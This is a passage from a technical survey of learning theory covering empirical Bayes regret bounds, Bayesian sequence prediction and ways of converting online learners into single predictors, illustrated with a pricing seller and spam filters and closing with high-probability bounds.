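In Robbins's first problem, which statisticians call the compound setting, the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are fixed unknown numbers, and the benchmark is the Bayes risk under their empirical distribution. Five years later he introduced the empirical Bayes setting, in which the parameters are i.i.d. draws from an unknown prior $G$ and the benchmark is the Bayes risk under $G$. The empirical Bayes setting is the standard case of a fixed but unknown distribution, except that the learner sees only a noisy observation of each instance. Hannan said in the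 interview that Robbins had both versions in mind in 1950 but could give only one talk, and thought the compound version would attract more attention.

Accident records provide a neat empirical Bayes example, which Zhang's survey of Robbins's work describes. Suppose each driver has a personal accident rate $\theta$, and the number of accidents they have in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$. Among 1,000 drivers, say 600 had no accident this year, 270 had one, 90 had two and the rest had more. How many accidents will the 600 drivers with clean records have next year, if traffic conditions stay the same? Estimating each driver's rate by their own record gives zero, which is clearly too low. Robbins's estimate for a driver with $y$ accidents is

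$$(y+1)\,\frac{\text{number of drivers with } y+1 \text{ accidents}}{\text{number of drivers with } y \text{ accidents}}.$$

For a clean record this is 270/600 = 0.45, so the 600 drivers should have about 270 accidents in total, the same as the number of drivers who had exactly one accident this year. The formula works because, for a Poisson variable, $\theta$ times the probability of $y$ accidents equals $(y+1)$ times the probability of $y+1$ accidents. Averaging both sides over the unknown prior gives the Bayes estimate in terms of the overall frequencies alone, which can be counted.

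In *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2021) bound how much squared error increases when the prior is unknown. They define total regret as the expected total error over $n$ instances minus $n$ times the Bayes risk, for the worst prior in a given family. This regret is $n$ times an excess risk, measured against the best rule for someone who knows the prior.

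They show that worst-case regret in the compound setting is at least as large as in the empirical Bayes setting. Write $B(G)$ for the Bayes risk under $G$ and $G_\theta$ for the empirical distribution of the parameters. Suppose some estimator $\hat\theta$ has compound regret of at most $r$ for every list of parameters. Now draw the parameters independently from $G$ and average:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; n\,\mathbb E[B(G_\theta)] + r \;\le\; n\,B(G) + r.$$

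The first inequality holds because an average is never above the worst case. The second is the hindsight inequality from the conversion proof: a rule tuned to the parameters that came up does at least as well as the rule tuned to $G$. For example, if each of ten patients is ill with probability one half, a particular ten may well split seven to three. Someone who knew the split would expect to get 13.9% of calls wrong instead of 15.9%. Together, the two inequalities imply that the estimator's empirical Bayes regret is also at most $r$, and that any lower bound for random parameters carries over to fixed ones.

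Total regret over $n$ instances also reduces to error on a single instance. With i.i.d. parameters the instances are interchangeable, so an estimator that treats them alike has the same expected error on each, and we can look at the last one. Its estimate is some function $\hat f$ of the last observation $Y_n$. The learner chooses $\hat f$ using the other $n-1$ observations, which are independent of the last instance and so amount to a training set. If $m_G(y)$ is the Bayes estimate, the mean of $\theta$ given $Y = y$, then

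$$\mathbb E\big(\hat f(Y_n) - \theta_n\big)^2 - B(G) = \mathbb E\big(\hat f(Y_n) - m_G(Y_n)\big)^2,$$

and the total regret is $n$ times this. A total regret of $r$ thus means an excess risk of $r/n$ on one fresh instance. Unlike the seller, the statistician doesn't have to pick a random round, because every estimate already uses all the data.

Polyanskiy and Wu study the Poisson model and the normal model, in which each observation is $\theta$ plus normal noise with variance 1. The table gives the best known bounds on total regret, up to constant factors, including results from 2026.

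| Model | Family of priors | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | bounded | $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ | $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ |
| Poisson | subexponential | $\log^3 n$ | $\log^3 n$ |
| Normal | bounded | $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ | $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ |
| Normal | subgaussian | $\log^2 n$ | $\log^3 n\,(\log\log n)^2$ |

Subexponential and subgaussian priors allow arbitrarily large parameters but make them very rare. The Poisson rows and all the lower bounds come from Polyanskiy and Wu, and Robbins's counting estimator attains both Poisson rates. Total regret therefore keeps growing, as R. S. Singh conjectured in 1979, but so slowly that the excess risk on one instance falls almost like $1/n$. Some limit on the tails is necessary, because if every prior is allowed in the normal model, total regret is about $n$, no better than the regret from reporting each observation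 as the estimate.

For the normal model, the best upper bound in 2021 was $\log^5 n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ that is about 66,000 if we ignore the constant, while reporting the raw observations has a total error of only 10,000. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Sharp regret–Hellinger bounds and optimal rates for Gaussian empirical Bayes*, closed the gap for bounded priors, and the same calculation with their rate gives about 17. The difficulty is that the Bayes estimate in this model is

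$$m_G(y) = y + \frac{f_G'(y)}{f_G(y)},$$

where $f_G$ is the density of the observations. The data allow a good estimate of $f_G$, but the formula also needs its derivative, and two functions can be close together while their derivatives are far apart. Chen and Wu get round this with polynomials, since a polynomial of low degree can't have a large derivative without being large itself, in a suitably weighted average. They approximate a ratio built from the true and estimated densities by a polynomial, and then choose the degree that best balances the approximation error against the bound on the derivative. They credit this idea to interactions with the AI model GPT-5.4. The optimal rate comes from an estimator that is mainly of theoretical interest, but a standard maximum-likelihood method, restricted to bounded priors, comes within a factor of $\log\log n$. For subgaussian priors, a gap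 of roughly one logarithm remains.

Other recent papers extend the theory beyond estimating a single number. *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (2026) bounds the regret of estimating powers and other smooth functions of $\theta$ in both models. *Merging of Bayes and quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes procedures for Poisson compound decisions* (2026) bounds the regret when each instance has several Poisson counts.

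### A Bayesian predictor on a random sequence

Robbins's methods estimate the prior from the data. A learner with a list of candidate distributions can instead spread weights over them and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Let $P$ be the true source of the sequence $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The learner gives each candidate source $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to 1, and forms the mixture

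$$Q(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

In each round she takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to $Q$, given what she has seen. The benchmark is a predictor who knows $P$ and always takes the best action for it.

Merhav and Feder bounded the expected regret of this learner. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives a short derivation for losses between 0 and 1. Let $a_t$ be the sum, over all possible next outcomes, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give them. The learner's action is the best one under $Q$, so under $P$ it can be worse than the ideal action by at most $a_t$. Pinsker's inequality then gives $a_t \le \sqrt{2 d_t}$, where $d_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, the expected value under $P$ of the logarithm of their ratio. These divergences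 add up, in expectation, to the divergence $D(P\|Q)$ between the distributions of the whole sequence. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

$$\text{expected average regret} \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb E\sqrt{2 d_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,D(P\|Q)}{n}}.$$

If the true source $P$ is among the candidates, $Q$ is always at least $w_P$ times $P$, so $D(P\|Q)$ is at most $\ln(1/w_P)$ however long the sequence is.

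The constant in the bound is the right one. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, $Q$ assigns heads a probability of 50%, and the learner breaks the tie by guessing tails. The learner's expected regret in that round is 0.10, and the bound is 0.1001. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, restate the bound with half this constant, but the coin example contradicts that version. They also prove a bound that holds with high probability, whereas the one above holds only on average over sequences.

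Suppose the seller's candidates are 100 possible shares of buyers with value 0.90, from 1% to 100%, with equal weights. She posts 0.90 when her current estimate of the share is above 4/9 and 0.40 otherwise. After 10,000 buyers, her expected average regret is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln 100/10{,}000}$, or about 0.030. Since the buyers are i.i.d. given the true share, this also bounds the expected excess risk of a price from a random round. This bound is exactly twice the Hedge bound for 100 prices. The Hedge bound holds for every sequence, while the Bayesian bound requires the true source to be on the list but compares the learner with the best predictor of any kind. Hutter also proves a bound that is tighter when the ideal predictor's loss is small. If that predictor never loses anything, the learner's expected total loss is at most $2\ln(1/w_P)$, which is about 9.2 here, even for an endless sequence.

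A list of 100 shares is a crude approximation, since the true share could be any number between 0 and 1. If the seller spreads her weight evenly over all of them, her estimate after seeing $k$ high values among $t$ buyers is $(k+1)/(t+2)$, a rule that goes back to Laplace. No single share has positive weight, so the bound $\ln(1/w_P)$ is useless. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, show instead that $D(P\|Q)$ is close to $\frac d2 \ln n + c$ for i.i.d. data from a smooth family with $d$ parameters. With one parameter and 10,000 buyers, the first term is 4.6, the same as for a list of 100 candidates. This makes sense because data from 10,000 buyers reveal the share to within about 0.01, which is only enough to distinguish about 100 values. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, prove a comparable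 result for sources that are dependent and change over time.

The weights in the mixture don't need to be an accurate belief, because in a smooth family a different choice changes only the constant $c$, as long as the weights are positive around the truth. Merhav and Feder point out that updating the weights is also a form of exponential weighting. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the data. This is Hedge's update with $\eta = 1$ when the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. In this special case, the starting weights are a Bayesian prior over distributions of buyers, not over buyers.

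Under this logarithmic loss, the learner's expected total regret is exactly $D(P\|Q)$. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* explains that if the true source is drawn at random according to the weights, the average of this regret is the mutual information between the source and the data, which measures how much information the data give about the source.

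All of this requires the true source to be among the candidates or, in the continuous case, within the family. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that when the source lies outside the class, there are problems in which some predictor achieves vanishing regret against the best member of the class, but no Bayesian predictor does, whatever its prior weights.

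## Which predictor should be used for the single round?

After 10,000 practice buyers, the seller has a price from each round and must choose one for the last sale. The conversion theorem uses the price from a random round, but other methods also have guarantees. In the table, $r$ is the expected average regret, $\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]/T$.

| Method | Guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random round | expected excess risk at most $r$ | nothing beyond the theorem's conditions |
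| Average of all predictors | expected excess risk at most $r$ | convex loss |
| Longest survivor | with probability $1-\delta$, error at most about $\frac{M+1}{T}\ln\frac{M+1}{\delta}$ | at most $M$ mistakes, and a learner that changes only after a mistake |
| Best of $K$ on a held-out test | expected excess risk at most $r+\sqrt{\ln K/(2m)}$ | $m$ extra instances |
| Penalised selection | with probability $1-\delta$, risk at most the learner's average loss plus $6\sqrt{\ln(2(T+1)/\delta)/T}$ | storage for all predictors |
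| Adaptive weights | expected excess risk at most $r$, and less if the early predictors differ in quality | a second use of half the data |
| Anytime conversion | expected excess risk at most $r$ after every round | convex loss, and gradients taken at the running average |
| Last point with linearly decaying steps | expected excess risk at most $r$ | convex loss, and $T$ known in advance |

### A random round or the average

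Using the predictor from a random round works for any loss, but it wastes data. The choice of round doesn't depend on what happens in the run, so the seller can draw the round number before she starts. If she draws 3,000, she needs only 2,999 practice buyers. On average she uses about half of the buyers and gets the same guarantee.

The average of all $T$ predictors uses the whole run. It needs a convex loss, which means that a blend of two predictors never loses more than the same blend of their losses. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of predictors:

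$$L\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T h_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(h_t).$$

The right-hand side is the expected risk of the predictor from a random round, so the average is never worse and is often better. Suppose a forecaster of a fair coin alternates between giving heads a 40% and a 60% chance. Under squared loss, each forecast has a risk of 0.26, while their average, 50%, has a risk of 0.25. The improvement under this loss always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.01. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved a high-probability version of the bound for averages.

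The seller's loss isn't convex, because revenue rises with the price up to the buyer's value and then drops to zero. Suppose buyers' values are 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. A price of 0.5 always sells and a price of 1 sells half of the time, so both earn 0.5 on average. The average of the two prices, 0.75, also sells half of the time, so it earns only 0.375 on average. If a seller alternates between 0.5 and 1, her average regret tends to zero, but her average price has an excess risk of 0.125 however long she practises.

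She could average Hedge's weights instead of the prices. The expected loss of a randomly drawn price is linear in the weights, so Jensen's inequality applies. If the averaged weights are one half on 0.5 and one half on 1, she flips a coin to choose between these prices and earns 0.5. But drawing from the averaged weights is the same as picking a random round and then drawing from that round's weights, so her expected earnings are no higher than with a random round.

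### Choosing by results

Posting the price from the round with the most revenue can fail badly because it tests each price on only one buyer, as in the example with a few buyers of value 1.00. Better selection rules test each predictor on many instances.

One old rule keeps the predictor that went longest without a mistake. Suppose the Perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes on 10,000 emails. It changes its filter only after a mistake, so it uses at most 26 filters, and one of them must have classified at least 384 emails in a row correctly. A filter that misfiles more than 2.05% of emails has less than a 1 in 2,600 chance of such a streak, so the chance that any of the 26 filters is this bad and still has one is below 1%. Picking the filter from a random round gives a much lower error bound of 0.25%, but that bound holds only on average over runs. The longest-streak rule also depends on clean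 labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect filter goes only about 20 emails between apparent mistakes.

Littlestone instead tests all the hypotheses from the run on fresh data and keeps the one that performs best there. The best hypothesis is at least as good as the average one, so the only additional error comes from the test. With $K$ candidates and $m$ test instances, this adds at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2m)}$ to the expected excess risk. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, this method has sharper high-probability bounds than the longest survivor.

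Suppose the seller practises on 8,000 buyers and tests her prices on the other 2,000. The bound is 0.017 for the practice plus 0.034 for the test, or 0.051 in total, which is over three times the random round's bound of 0.0152. But in the market where values are 0.40 or 0.90 with equal probability, the test selects the best price, 0.90, in more than 99.99% of runs, as long as she tried that price during practice. So these bounds are a poor guide to which method would earn more in this market.

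Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid setting data aside. A predictor fixed after $t$ of the $T$ instances hasn't seen the remaining $T-t$, so they can serve as its test set. Their rule computes each predictor's average loss on those later instances, adds the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T(T+1)/\delta)}{2(T-t)}},$$

and picks the predictor with the lowest total. The penalty prevents a late predictor from winning after a short lucky streak. With 10,000 instances and $\delta = 0.01$, it is 0.034 for the initial predictor and 0.34 for one with only 100 instances left. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the chosen predictor exceeds the learner's average loss by at most $6\sqrt{\ln(2(T+1)/\delta)/T}$. This is 0.23 for 10,000 instances, which is too large to be of much use to the seller, and 0.026 for a million.

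### Weights that never do worse than a random round

Picking the predictor with the best score can do worse than picking one at random. Suppose predictor A always scores 0.5, and predictor B scores 0.6 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.36. B has the higher score 60% of the time, so picking the higher scorer gives an average of 0.416, compared with 0.43 for a random choice. Bhaskara and colleagues looked for a rule that uses the scores but never does worse than a random choice.

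They start with two predictors that succeed with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$. The rule tries each one once, independently. If exactly one succeeds, the rule picks that one, and otherwise it flips a coin. The chance that only the first succeeds is $x_1(1-x_2)$, and the chance that only the second succeeds is $x_2(1-x_1)$. These differ by $x_1-x_2$, so the rule picks the first predictor with probability $\frac12+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}$. Its overall chance of success is therefore

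$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the value of a random choice, and the rule's gain over it is half the squared difference between the two success rates. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the rule succeeds 78% of the time instead of 70%.

For scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ between 0 and 1, the rule gives the first predictor a weight of $\frac12+\frac{y_1-y_2}{2}$. This weight is linear in each score, so its expected value depends only on the true means, and erratic scores give a predictor no advantage. In the example with A and B, the rule's value is 0.4398, a small improvement on 0.43. Bhaskara and colleagues also tested a single step of exponential weights numerically and, at every learning rate, found a case in which it did worse than the benchmark it started from.

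With more than two predictors, the rule flips a coin for each one, which lands heads with probability equal to that predictor's score. It picks at random among the heads, or among all predictors if there are none. The weights are the resulting probabilities, averaged over the coin flips. If the predictors' true success rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain over a random choice is at least

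$$\Big(1-\prod_k(1-x_k)\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

If one predictor out of 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the rule always picks it, while choosing at random picks it 1% of the time. The rule is also admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. A similar construction improves on any fixed benchmark, such as one that favours later rounds. But no rule can be safe against two different benchmarks. When two predictors are almost equally good, a safe rule must on average give them almost exactly the benchmark's weights, and it can't do this for both benchmarks.

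To use this for online-to-batch conversion, the learner first runs on all $T$ instances as usual. Each predictor $t$ from the first half of the run is then scored on instance $T/2+t$. None of these predictors has seen its test instance, and no two share one, so the scores are independent given the predictors. With probability one half, the final predictor is drawn from the first half using the adaptive weights. Otherwise, it is the predictor from a random round in the second half. Its expected risk is never higher than that of a predictor from a random round of the whole run, and is lower by at least half the gain above, computed for the first-half predictors.

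Suppose the seller's first 1,000 prices earn 0.25 on average from a new buyer and the other 9,000 earn 0.44. Using the price from a random round earns 0.421 on average, and the adaptive weights raise this to 0.428. The improvement is small because, with many rounds, the weights are roughly proportional to the success rates, so a poor price still gets more than half the weight of a good one. Discarding the first half of the rounds would earn 0.44 here, but it would do worse than a random round if the early prices were the better ones.

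The second use of the data is necessary in general, because any rule that departs from equal weights but scores each predictor only on the instance from its own round does worse than equal weights in some environment. To prove this for two predictors, suppose the rule departs from equal weights after the first predictor fails. Let the second predictor be as good as the first whenever the first succeeds, so that the choice matters only after a failure. After a failure, let the second succeed with probability $z$, for some $z$ at which the rule on average gives more weight to one of the two. Let the first predictor's success rate be below $z$ if the rule favours the first, and above $z$ if it favours the second. The rule then favours the worse predictor. The earlier example, in which a rule lost 0.018, is this construction with $z = 0.4$ and a success rate of 0.7 for the first predictor. The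 argument for a rule that departs after a success is the same with the roles swapped.

### The last predictor

Most people who train a model keep the last version. The basic proof doesn't cover this choice, because it bounds the sum of the excess risks over all rounds, and the last round is only one term in that sum. A seller who posts 0.90 for 9,999 rounds and then switches to 1.00 has a small average regret, but she never makes a sale at her last price.

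Gradient descent doesn't switch so suddenly, but its last point can also be worse than its average. In each round, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the current loss. Suppose it minimises $|w|$ from $w = 0.05$ with steps of size 0.1. It then alternates between $0.05$ and $-0.05$ forever. The average tends to zero, the best point, but the last point is always 0.05 away.

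*Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Condat and Richtárik, 2026) gives the exact worst-case error of the last point. It assumes a convex loss and noisy gradients that are correct on average. The method can include a penalty that sets many parameters to exactly zero, which makes averaging unattractive because points with zeros in different places have an average with few zeros. With constant steps, noise from $k$ steps before the end affects the last point in proportion to $1/k$, and these contributions add up to roughly $\ln T$ over $T$ steps. No analysis can remove this factor, since some problems attain the bound. When noise dominates, the worst-case error with the best constant step is about 1.6 times the optimum after 10,000 steps and 1.9 times after a million. Using smaller steps towards the end removes the logarithm.

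### The anytime conversion

Cutkosky (2019), in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, gave the current point a guarantee in every round by changing where the learner takes its gradients. Each round has four steps:

1. The online learner outputs a point $w_t$.
2. The algorithm computes the running average $x_t = (w_1+\dots+w_t)/t$.
3. A fresh instance arrives, and the algorithm takes the gradient $g_t$ of its loss at $x_t$.
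4. The learner receives $g_t$ and treats $\langle g_t, w_t\rangle$ as its loss for the round.

In the classical conversion, the gradient in the third step comes from $w_t$, and the averaging happens only at the end. In the anytime conversion, the average is itself the point under test, and the learner's own outputs never face an instance. Let $R_T = \sum_t \langle g_t, w_t-x^*\rangle$ be the learner's regret against the best point $x^*$. Then, for convex losses,

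$$\mathbb E[L(x_T)]-L(x^*) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb E[R_T]}{T}.$$

The proof starts from convexity, which gives $L(x_t)-L(x^*) \le \langle g_t, x_t-x^*\rangle$ in expectation. The right-hand side splits into $\langle g_t, w_t-x^*\rangle$, which is the learner's regret in round $t$, and $\langle g_t, x_t-w_t\rangle$. By the definition of the average,

$$x_t-w_t=(t-1)(x_{t-1}-x_t).$$

A second use of convexity therefore bounds the leftover part by $(t-1)\,[L(x_{t-1})-L(x_t)]$ in expectation. Moving this to the left and summing over rounds gives

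$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\big[t\,L(x_t)-(t-1)\,L(x_{t-1})\big] \;\le\; T\,L(x^*)+\mathbb E[R_T].$$

The sum on the left telescopes to $T\,L(x_T)$, and dividing by $T$ finishes the proof.

If the learner has a regret bound for every $T$, one can stop at any time and use the current point as the predictor. But unlike the methods above, this conversion changes the run, so it can't turn the records of a finished run into a predictor. It also doesn't help the seller, because averaging prices fails no matter where the gradients come from.

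### Linear decay and Schedule-Free training

Practitioners usually get a good last point by shrinking the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, as training goes on. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, derived such a schedule from regret bounds. Their method takes the steps

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)g_t, \qquad \eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt T},$$

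where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best point and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. For convex losses, the last point has an expected excess risk of at most $DG/\sqrt T$. No method has a better worst-case guarantee, even in the constant.

The schedule works because it reproduces averaging. Constant steps with the same gradients would give the points $z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta g_t$, starting from $z_1=x_1$. The gradient from step $t$ affects $T-t$ of the $T$ points $z_1,\dots,z_T$, so it has a weight of $1-t/T$ in their average. In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, the gradient from step 250 has a weight of 75%. The linear schedule uses the same weights, so $x_T$ is the average of $z_1,\dots,z_T$. As before, this differs from the classical conversion because the gradients are computed at the points $x_t$.

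Condat and Richtárik worked out the best schedule for their setting. If $\sigma$ bounds the gradient noise, the schedule's worst-case error is close to $D\sigma/\sqrt{T+\ln T+1.77}$ for large $T$. After 10,000 steps, this is only 0.05% below $D\sigma/\sqrt T$, the error that linear decay achieves to leading order.

Linear decay requires the length of the run in advance. Schedule-Free training, which Defazio and coauthors introduced in 2024, doesn't. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, gives the method as

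$$y_t=(1-\beta)z_t+\beta x_t, \qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\gamma g_t, \qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{z_{t+1}-x_t}{t+1},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at $y_t$ and $x_t$ is the model to keep. With $\beta=0$, the gradients come from the unaveraged points, as in the classical conversion. With $\beta=1$, they come from the average, which is the anytime conversion applied to gradient descent. Values around 0.9 work well in practice. For convex losses, the average regret of the points $z_t$ bounds the expected excess risk of $x_T$.

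### Optimistic conversions

Gradients taken at the average also vary less over time, because the average moves less and less during the run. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $C$ times the distance moved, an optimistic learner can exploit this. It predicts the next gradient from earlier ones and updates before receiving it. Cutkosky combined such a learner with the anytime conversion and obtained an excess risk of order $C/T^{3/2}+\sigma/\sqrt T$. With a separate reduction, which starts from an adaptive online algorithm, he improved the first term to $C/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

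Yan, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality*, put the guess into the conversion instead. Their averages give round $t$ a weight of $t$. The algorithm takes the gradient $g_t$ at a provisional average $\tilde x_t$, in which the learner's previous output $w_{t-1}$ stands in for $w_t$. The learner can therefore see $g_t$ before it chooses $w_t$. With exact gradients and $A_T = T(T+1)/2$, the total weight, their conversion gives

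$$A_T\,[L(x_T)-L(x^*)] \le \sum_{t=1}^T t\,\langle g_t, w_t-x^*\rangle+\sum_{t=1}^T t\,\langle \nabla L(x_t)-g_t,\; w_t-w_{t-1}\rangle.$$

The second sum is the extra error from looking ahead. The averages $x_t$ and $\tilde x_t$ differ only slightly, so by smoothness this sum is at most $2C\sum_t\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2$. If gradient descent uses $g_t$ when choosing $w_t$, with a step size of $\frac{1}{4C}$, the first sum is at most $2CD^2-2C\sum_t\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2$. The movement terms cancel when the two bounds are added, and the excess is at most $4CD^2/(T(T+1))$. After 100 steps, this bound is about one sixth of the worst case for ordinary gradient descent. With certain step sizes, the method is identical to Nesterov's accelerated gradient method from 1983, so the conversion also explains why that method is fast.

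Acceleration helps much less for a learner that sees one fresh instance per step, because the gradients are noisy and the $\sigma/\sqrt T$ part of the error remains. Yan and colleagues also have a version that doesn't require the value of $C$, but it does require a bounded parameter set and the number of steps in advance.

### Evidence from neural networks

Results that assume a convex loss don't apply to training neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. For example, two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may produce a useless network. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether averaging and decay help in a large network.

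Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep-learning tasks. On the image benchmark ImageNet, linear decay had an error rate of 23.1%, compared with 33.0% for a constant learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the error rates were 4.35% and 8.04%. The two schedules did equally well on a recommendation task. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) write in *Anytime Pretraining* that *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) showed that convex bounds for the last point closely predict how practical schedules behave in large models. The language-model experiments in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) use linear decay partly for this reason.

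Meterez and colleagues tested whether averaging can replace learning-rate decay. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on up to 32 times the standard amount of data for its size, and one with 300 million on up to 16 times. One run used a constant learning rate and another a rate proportional to roughly $1/\sqrt t$, both with averaged parameters. They compared these runs with cosine decay, a common schedule, tuned separately for each training length. The single averaged runs reached a similar loss at almost every length. Earlier work had found that averaging over a fixed window doesn't fully match decay, but here the window grew with the length of the run. The paper's proofs cover only linear regression.

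If learning-rate decay and averaging have the same effect, using both should be little better than using one. *Through the River* (2025) provides evidence for this. A short phase of decay sharply reduced the loss of a language model trained at a constant learning rate with AdamW, a standard optimiser. The same phase had almost no effect on a model trained with the Schedule-Free version of AdamW, and extra averaging didn't help that model either. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varies the final learning rates and the averaging separately and finds that they interact.

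Schedule-Free training has had mixed results at scale. Defazio found that the original method broke down at batches of 2 million tokens (pieces of text), while AdamW with linear decay still worked at batches almost twice as large. Restoring momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, fixed this. With further changes, the method reached the same loss as the best schedules with 31% less training on a model with 500 million parameters, but this was a very long run of 1,000 tokens per parameter. In runs of 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, its final loss was no better. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Schedule-Free AdamW was also sensitive to its momentum settings, so these still need tuning.

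*Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (Chae and Kim, 2026) proves that for smooth non-convex losses, the gradients at the points $y_t$ become small at the best possible rate. This is much weaker than a bound on excess risk, because the loss can be nearly flat around a point and still be far above its minimum. The paper also finds, in a numerical worst-case analysis, that the averaged points $x_t$, which practitioners keep, can be worse than the points $y_t$.

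## How likely is the guarantee to hold in a single run?

The seller's bound of 0.0152 applies to an average over imaginary repetitions of her whole practice. She practises only once, draws one round and meets one last buyer, and any of these steps can go badly. Her 10,000 buyers may be unrepresentative and lead Hedge to the wrong prices. She may draw one of the poor early rounds. The last buyer may refuse a good price.

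Most high-probability bounds cover only bad luck in the training data, which here means the buyers the seller learned from. The random choice of which training round's price to use needs a separate argument. No amount of training can reduce the chance that the new buyer is unusual.

### The basic bound

We can treat Hedge's predictor in round $t$ as the whole set of weights, with a loss equal to the weighted average of the losses of the 100 prices. This removes the randomness of Hedge's picks and leaves only the data random, so the regret bound of 152 holds in every run.

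In expectation, the loss in a round equals the risk of that round's predictor. In a single run they differ by

$$X_t = L(h_t) - \ell(h_t, z_t),$$

which has mean zero given the past. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence. Its terms can depend on one another, since $h_t$ depends on all earlier buyers, but past terms never shift the mean of the next one, so the terms tend to cancel out. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality says how well. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

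$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(h_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(h_t,z_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

The benchmark needs a similar step. The best price $h^*$ may do worse on the training buyers than its risk suggests, but the probability that its average loss exceeds its risk by more than the same square root is at most $\delta$. The regret bound connects the two steps, so with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

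$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(h_t)-L(h^*) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{T}}.$$

This two-step proof appears in Audibert's *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* (2007). For the seller, $\delta = 0.05$ gives 0.0152 + 0.0245, so her average excess risk over the rounds is at most about 0.040 with probability at least 0.90. Applying the inequality once to Kakade's $Z_t$, the learner's bad luck minus that of $h^*$, again gives a bound of 0.040, but with probability 0.95, because only one event can go wrong instead of two. Raising the probability to 0.999 increases the bound only to 0.052.

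If the loss is convex, this bound also holds for the average predictor, by Jensen's inequality. The seller's loss isn't convex, so she still has to draw a round. Prices on the grid never have negative excess risk, so Markov's inequality applies. If the average excess risk over the rounds is at most 0.040, at most a fifth of the draws can give a price with excess risk above 0.20. The chance of bad training data is at most 5% and the chance of a bad draw is at most 20%, so her excess risk is at most 0.20 with probability at least 0.75.

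The seller gets a better bound by applying Markov's inequality directly to the expectation. Her excess risk is then at most 0.0152/0.25, or about 0.061, with the same probability of 0.75. The high-probability bound is still useful for assessing the run she had, but it doesn't help with the draw. At 99% confidence, Markov's inequality gives 1.52, which is uninformative because no loss exceeds 1. The draw therefore weakens her guarantee the most, and she has to test her prices on further buyers to improve it.

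### When mistakes are rare

The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality allows for losses that vary as much as a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The losses of a filter that misfiles one email in a hundred vary much less, and a bound that accounts for this is much smaller.

Suppose the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence, and let $p_t$ be the error rate of its filter in round $t$. If $X_t$ is now 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then

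$$\mathbb E[e^{-X_t}\mid \text{past}] = 1-(1-e^{-1})\,p_t \;\le\; e^{-(1-1/e)\,p_t}.$$

Multiplying over the rounds shows that $\exp\big((1-1/e)\sum p_t-\sum X_t\big)$ has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p_t \;\le\; 1.59\;\frac{M+\ln(1/\delta)}{T}.$$

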